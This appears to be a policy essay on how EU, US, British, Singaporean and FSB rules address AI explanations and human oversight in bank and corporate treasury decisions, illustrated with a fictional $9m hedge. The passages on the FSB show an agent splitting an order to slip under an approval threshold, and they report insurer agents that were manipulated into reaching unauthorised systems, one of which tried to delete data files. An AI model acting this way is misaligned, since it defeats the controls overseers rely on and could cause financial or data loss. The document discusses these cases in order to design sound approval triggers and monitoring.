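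Some binding rules do apply to the manufacturer, but they don't mention AI. Accounting standards require documentation if the firm uses hedge accounting. German company law protects managers from liability for a business decision that goes wrong if they could reasonably believe they had adequate information. Managers who approved a hedge because "dollar receipts look strong" might find it hard to argue that they could reasonably believe this.

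### Law, guidance and who benefits

A firm that breaks a binding rule can face a fine or a lawsuit. Guidance describes what a regulator would like to see. A firm can depart from it, but a bank may have to justify doing so to its supervisor. Whom a rule protects also matters, because an explanation written for a refused borrower is of little use to someone reviewing a hedge.

| | Protects customers and other individuals | Controls how a firm manages its own risks |
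|---|---|---|
| Binding law | The EU AI Act's high-risk duties; American rules on refusing credit; Britain's Consumer Duty | Minimum liquidity rules for banks |
| Guidance | The British conduct regulator's examples of good practice | The FSB's practices; American, British and Singaporean guidance on model and AI risk |

Liquidity rules are the binding law that most closely applies to the cash buffer. Large banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover their net outflows over 30 days of stress. If those outflows would be €500m, a bank can't follow an AI recommendation to hold €480m in liquid assets, however good the explanation. The rules set this minimum but leave the bank to decide what its reviewers should see before they approve a change.

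### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems for uses it lists as high-risk. Two of these uses are financial: assessing an individual's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the creditworthiness category. The list does not include hedging a company's dollar exposure or sizing its cash buffer, whether the company is a manufacturer or a bank.

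A treasury could still come within the Act in less obvious ways. If the manufacturer also sold to self-employed people on credit and used AI to score how likely they were to pay, it would probably be assessing individuals' creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so using AI to grade analysts' reviews could be high-risk even though the hedging recommendations were not. Counting the seeded errors each analyst signed off on wouldn't raise this problem, because it doesn't need AI.

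Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires that these people have a reason to use that authority. A lender could train Karl, the fictional reviewer who signed 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations, give him a working override button, and plausibly claim to meet every item on the list, though it is debatable whether his oversight would be "effective".

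Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This helps a refused borrower decide whether to complain. It doesn't help the loan officer, who needed an explanation before the decision, and it doesn't require the lender to show what would have changed the result.

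Lenders have more time to prepare for the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

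### What customers can ask for

American credit law comes close to requiring faithful explanations. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, at once or on request, and the official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision doesn't meet this requirement. Businesses can ask for reasons too, so a company that has lost a credit line it was counting on for its buffer may have a stronger right to a faithful explanation from its bank than its own analyst has to one from the treasury system.

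Britain has no AI-specific financial rules. Its conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), relies on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA wants customers to understand when a firm is using AI, what role it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA accepts that firms can't always explain a complex system in technical detail. It also criticises firms that assume AI-generated text is clear without testing it on anyone, or that explain how a model works instead of showing good results.

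That advice is sensible for customers, but the analyst with the $9m hedge needs much of the detail that firms would leave out by following it. A bank that reused its customer explanations for internal review would omit the invoices.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's examples are also relevant to tools that staff use to support their decisions. The examples, which include 20 short case studies, apply to regulated firms and are illustrative. The FCA leaves each firm to judge how much a particular use requires.

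### The FSB's practices

The FSB published the final version of its *Sound Practices* on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across an organisation and eight on managing it from selection to use. The FSB presents them as a practical toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). In its June draft, the FSB called them a "menu" and said that following them doesn't release a firm from local law.

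The final text also gives advice on explainable systems and compensating controls. InfoCom reports that it bases the level of human oversight on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is. If two systems recommend the same $9m hedge, a bank should therefore supervise the less explainable one more closely.

Under the draft's test, meaningful oversight requires the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and a reviewer can have some of these without the others. An analyst who can't open the invoices lacks the ability, and one who can see the duplicate but can't delay the order lacks the authority. An analyst with both still has an incentive to sign if their manager counts how many approvals they complete each hour.

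The advice on approval triggers matters most for AI agents. The draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The final version asks for clear, risk-based triggers. A threshold on each transaction is simple to write, but an agent can easily get round it, even by accident. Suppose an agent must seek approval for any forward above $8m, and its goal is to hedge 90 per cent of expected receipts. It could sell $5m forward and then $4m without seeking approval. A better trigger would count the total sold against the same receipts, including hedges the firm already holds. Other triggers could be a new bank account, a changed risk target, or a hedge that includes a view on the dollar.

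This kind of behaviour also helps explain why the FSB dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The draft had suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to agents. The final guidance instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as CNA reported. A junior employee with an $8m limit would normally know that splitting a $9m order defeats the purpose of the limit, and would worry about being caught, but a firm can't assume that an agent would do either. The comparison with employees was somewhat useful as a reminder to give each agent a defined role and limited access, but firms can do this without it.

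An approval trigger also needs software that prevents the agent from acting until someone approves, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. In one of the FSB's case studies, according to DIGIT, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

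Human approval of every important action may become impractical as agents multiply. TechCentral cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, though 29 per cent were only piloting them. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB expected in its draft that AI would increasingly monitor other AI and alert people when something drifted. The article also reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. Such a monitor could compare every order with the $8m limit, but if it read the same ledger as the hedging system, it would not catch the duplicated invoice. The FSB's draft left accountability with institutions and individuals even where machines do most of the monitoring, so somebody would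 still be accountable for a hedge that no person had examined.

### Effective challenge

Banks used models to measure risk long before language models existed. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set a standard for questioning those models in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

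SR 11-7 made effective challenge depend on incentives, competence and influence, which are nearly the same as the FSB's incentive, ability and authority. Incentives are better when the challengers didn't build the model and their pay doesn't depend on its approval. Competence means understanding the model and how the bank uses it. Influence, without which even a highly competent validator can't provide effective challenge, comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

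The people who validate a model should generally be independent of both its developers and its users. The treasury analyst is a user, so the analyst's objections can't replace independent validation. SR 11-7 noted that users tend to challenge the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and may ignore the rest.

Validation can't replace the analyst's review either, because validation tests the model, while the analyst checks a single recommendation. A validator who found the receipts forecast sound in March couldn't have known that someone would enter an invoice twice in June. A bank needs both kinds of review, and it could validate its models to a high standard while its analysts simply approved every recommendation.

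In 2026 the American banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank used the hedging system, the statistical forecast of receipts could fall within the guidance, but the language model that writes the reasons for the hedge and the agent that drafts the order would not. The general duty to run a bank safely and soundly still covers both, but the part of the system most likely to produce a persuasive and unfaithful explanation has the least specific guidance.

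Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five model risk principles for banks in 2023, in supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk when a model performs poorly. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Validators should challenge models independently and effectively, and a senior manager should be accountable for the whole framework. A model that is hard to explain counts as more complex, which is one reason for the bank to examine it more closely. The principles do not specify what a reviewer should see about any one output.

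In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all the financial institutions it regulates. It took comments until the end of January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition period once the guidelines were final. Firms would judge how much each use of AI matters by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Including reliance is useful because it can lead firms to ask whether their human reviewers reduce it. If analysts approve almost everything, the firm relies on the system about as much as it would without them. The authority's guidelines aren't law, so breaching them isn't an offence, but it can affect how risky the authority considers a firm.

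### Principles or testable requirements?

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep its final report principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. In particular, it didn't want the practices and case studies to become prescriptive requirements. This concern is realistic even though the practices are voluntary. Skadden expected them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), and a bank may find it hard to tell a supervisor that it has ignored a practice every competitor follows.

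The industry has a good case for its view. A rule requiring Shapley values for every recommendation would have produced a precise explanation of the $10m forecast but not of why the hedge exceeded the limit. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, as the "synthetic employees" advice did in four months. A single standard of review would not suit both large hedges and routine transfers.

Two individual respondents to the draft wanted testable requirements. Devin proposed that firms keep evidence for each decision in which they materially rely on AI, such as those on credit, capital allocation or market execution. Administrative and other low-risk uses would face lighter requirements, and firms could choose their own technology. Stephen T wanted to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control" and suggested, among other things, that firms test whether they can switch an agent off.

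GFMA broadly agreed with the draft's account of the benefits and risks, and so did the *Response to Consultation* from Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation. The disagreement is therefore not mainly about the dangers. A requirement can also be testable without prescribing a method. For example, a rule could require a firm to know how often its reviewers sign recommendations that contain a known error. An examiner could check the figure, and the firm would be free to choose any model and any explanation. Requiring a particular type of explanation is prescriptive, and it may not help.

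GFMA's case is therefore convincing on methods but much weaker on results. A firm that promises "appropriate human oversight" can meet that promise by having Karl as the reviewer. Testable requirements also have problems. Devin's evidence might become a file of completed forms, and firms that had to report how many seeded errors their analysts caught would be tempted to plant obvious ones. Small treasuries also have too few hedges to measure any reviewer's performance reliably. A reasonable compromise would require large financial firms to test their reviewers on high-stakes decisions. The firms would design the tests, but someone independent would choose the errors.

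### Which demands does a rule impose?

Few of the tests that make an explanation followable have any legal force, and those that do apply to other decisions.

| Demand | Closest binding rule | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is traceable | The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs | The FSB's draft suggests tracing an agent's steps |
| It is open about uncertainty | The AI Act requires developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy, but not a range for each output | The FSB's draft includes the range of output among the things to assess |
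| It is faithful | Regulation B, for refusals of credit | The FSB's draft defines explainability by how the model produces its output |
| It is cheap to check, compares the action with the next best one, and shows what would reverse it | None of the rules above | None specifically |
| The reviewer can refuse | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, for high-risk uses | The FSB's test of ability, authority and incentive |
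| The reviewer forms a view before seeing the answer | None of the rules above | Independent validation, but of the model |
| The firm measures whether reviewers catch errors | None of the rules above | The FSB's draft suggests investigating constant approval |

The manufacturer can make any of these demands binding on its own staff by putting them in its treasury policy. For example, the policy could require that no forward above $5m goes to the bank until the reviewer has checked the largest invoices against the ledger and recorded what level of receipts would change the recommendation. An internal auditor could test compliance with that rule in an afternoon. If the system comes from a vendor, the manufacturer also needs a contract that gives it access to the invoices, the forecast range and the reruns, because its analysts can't check what the vendor won't show them.
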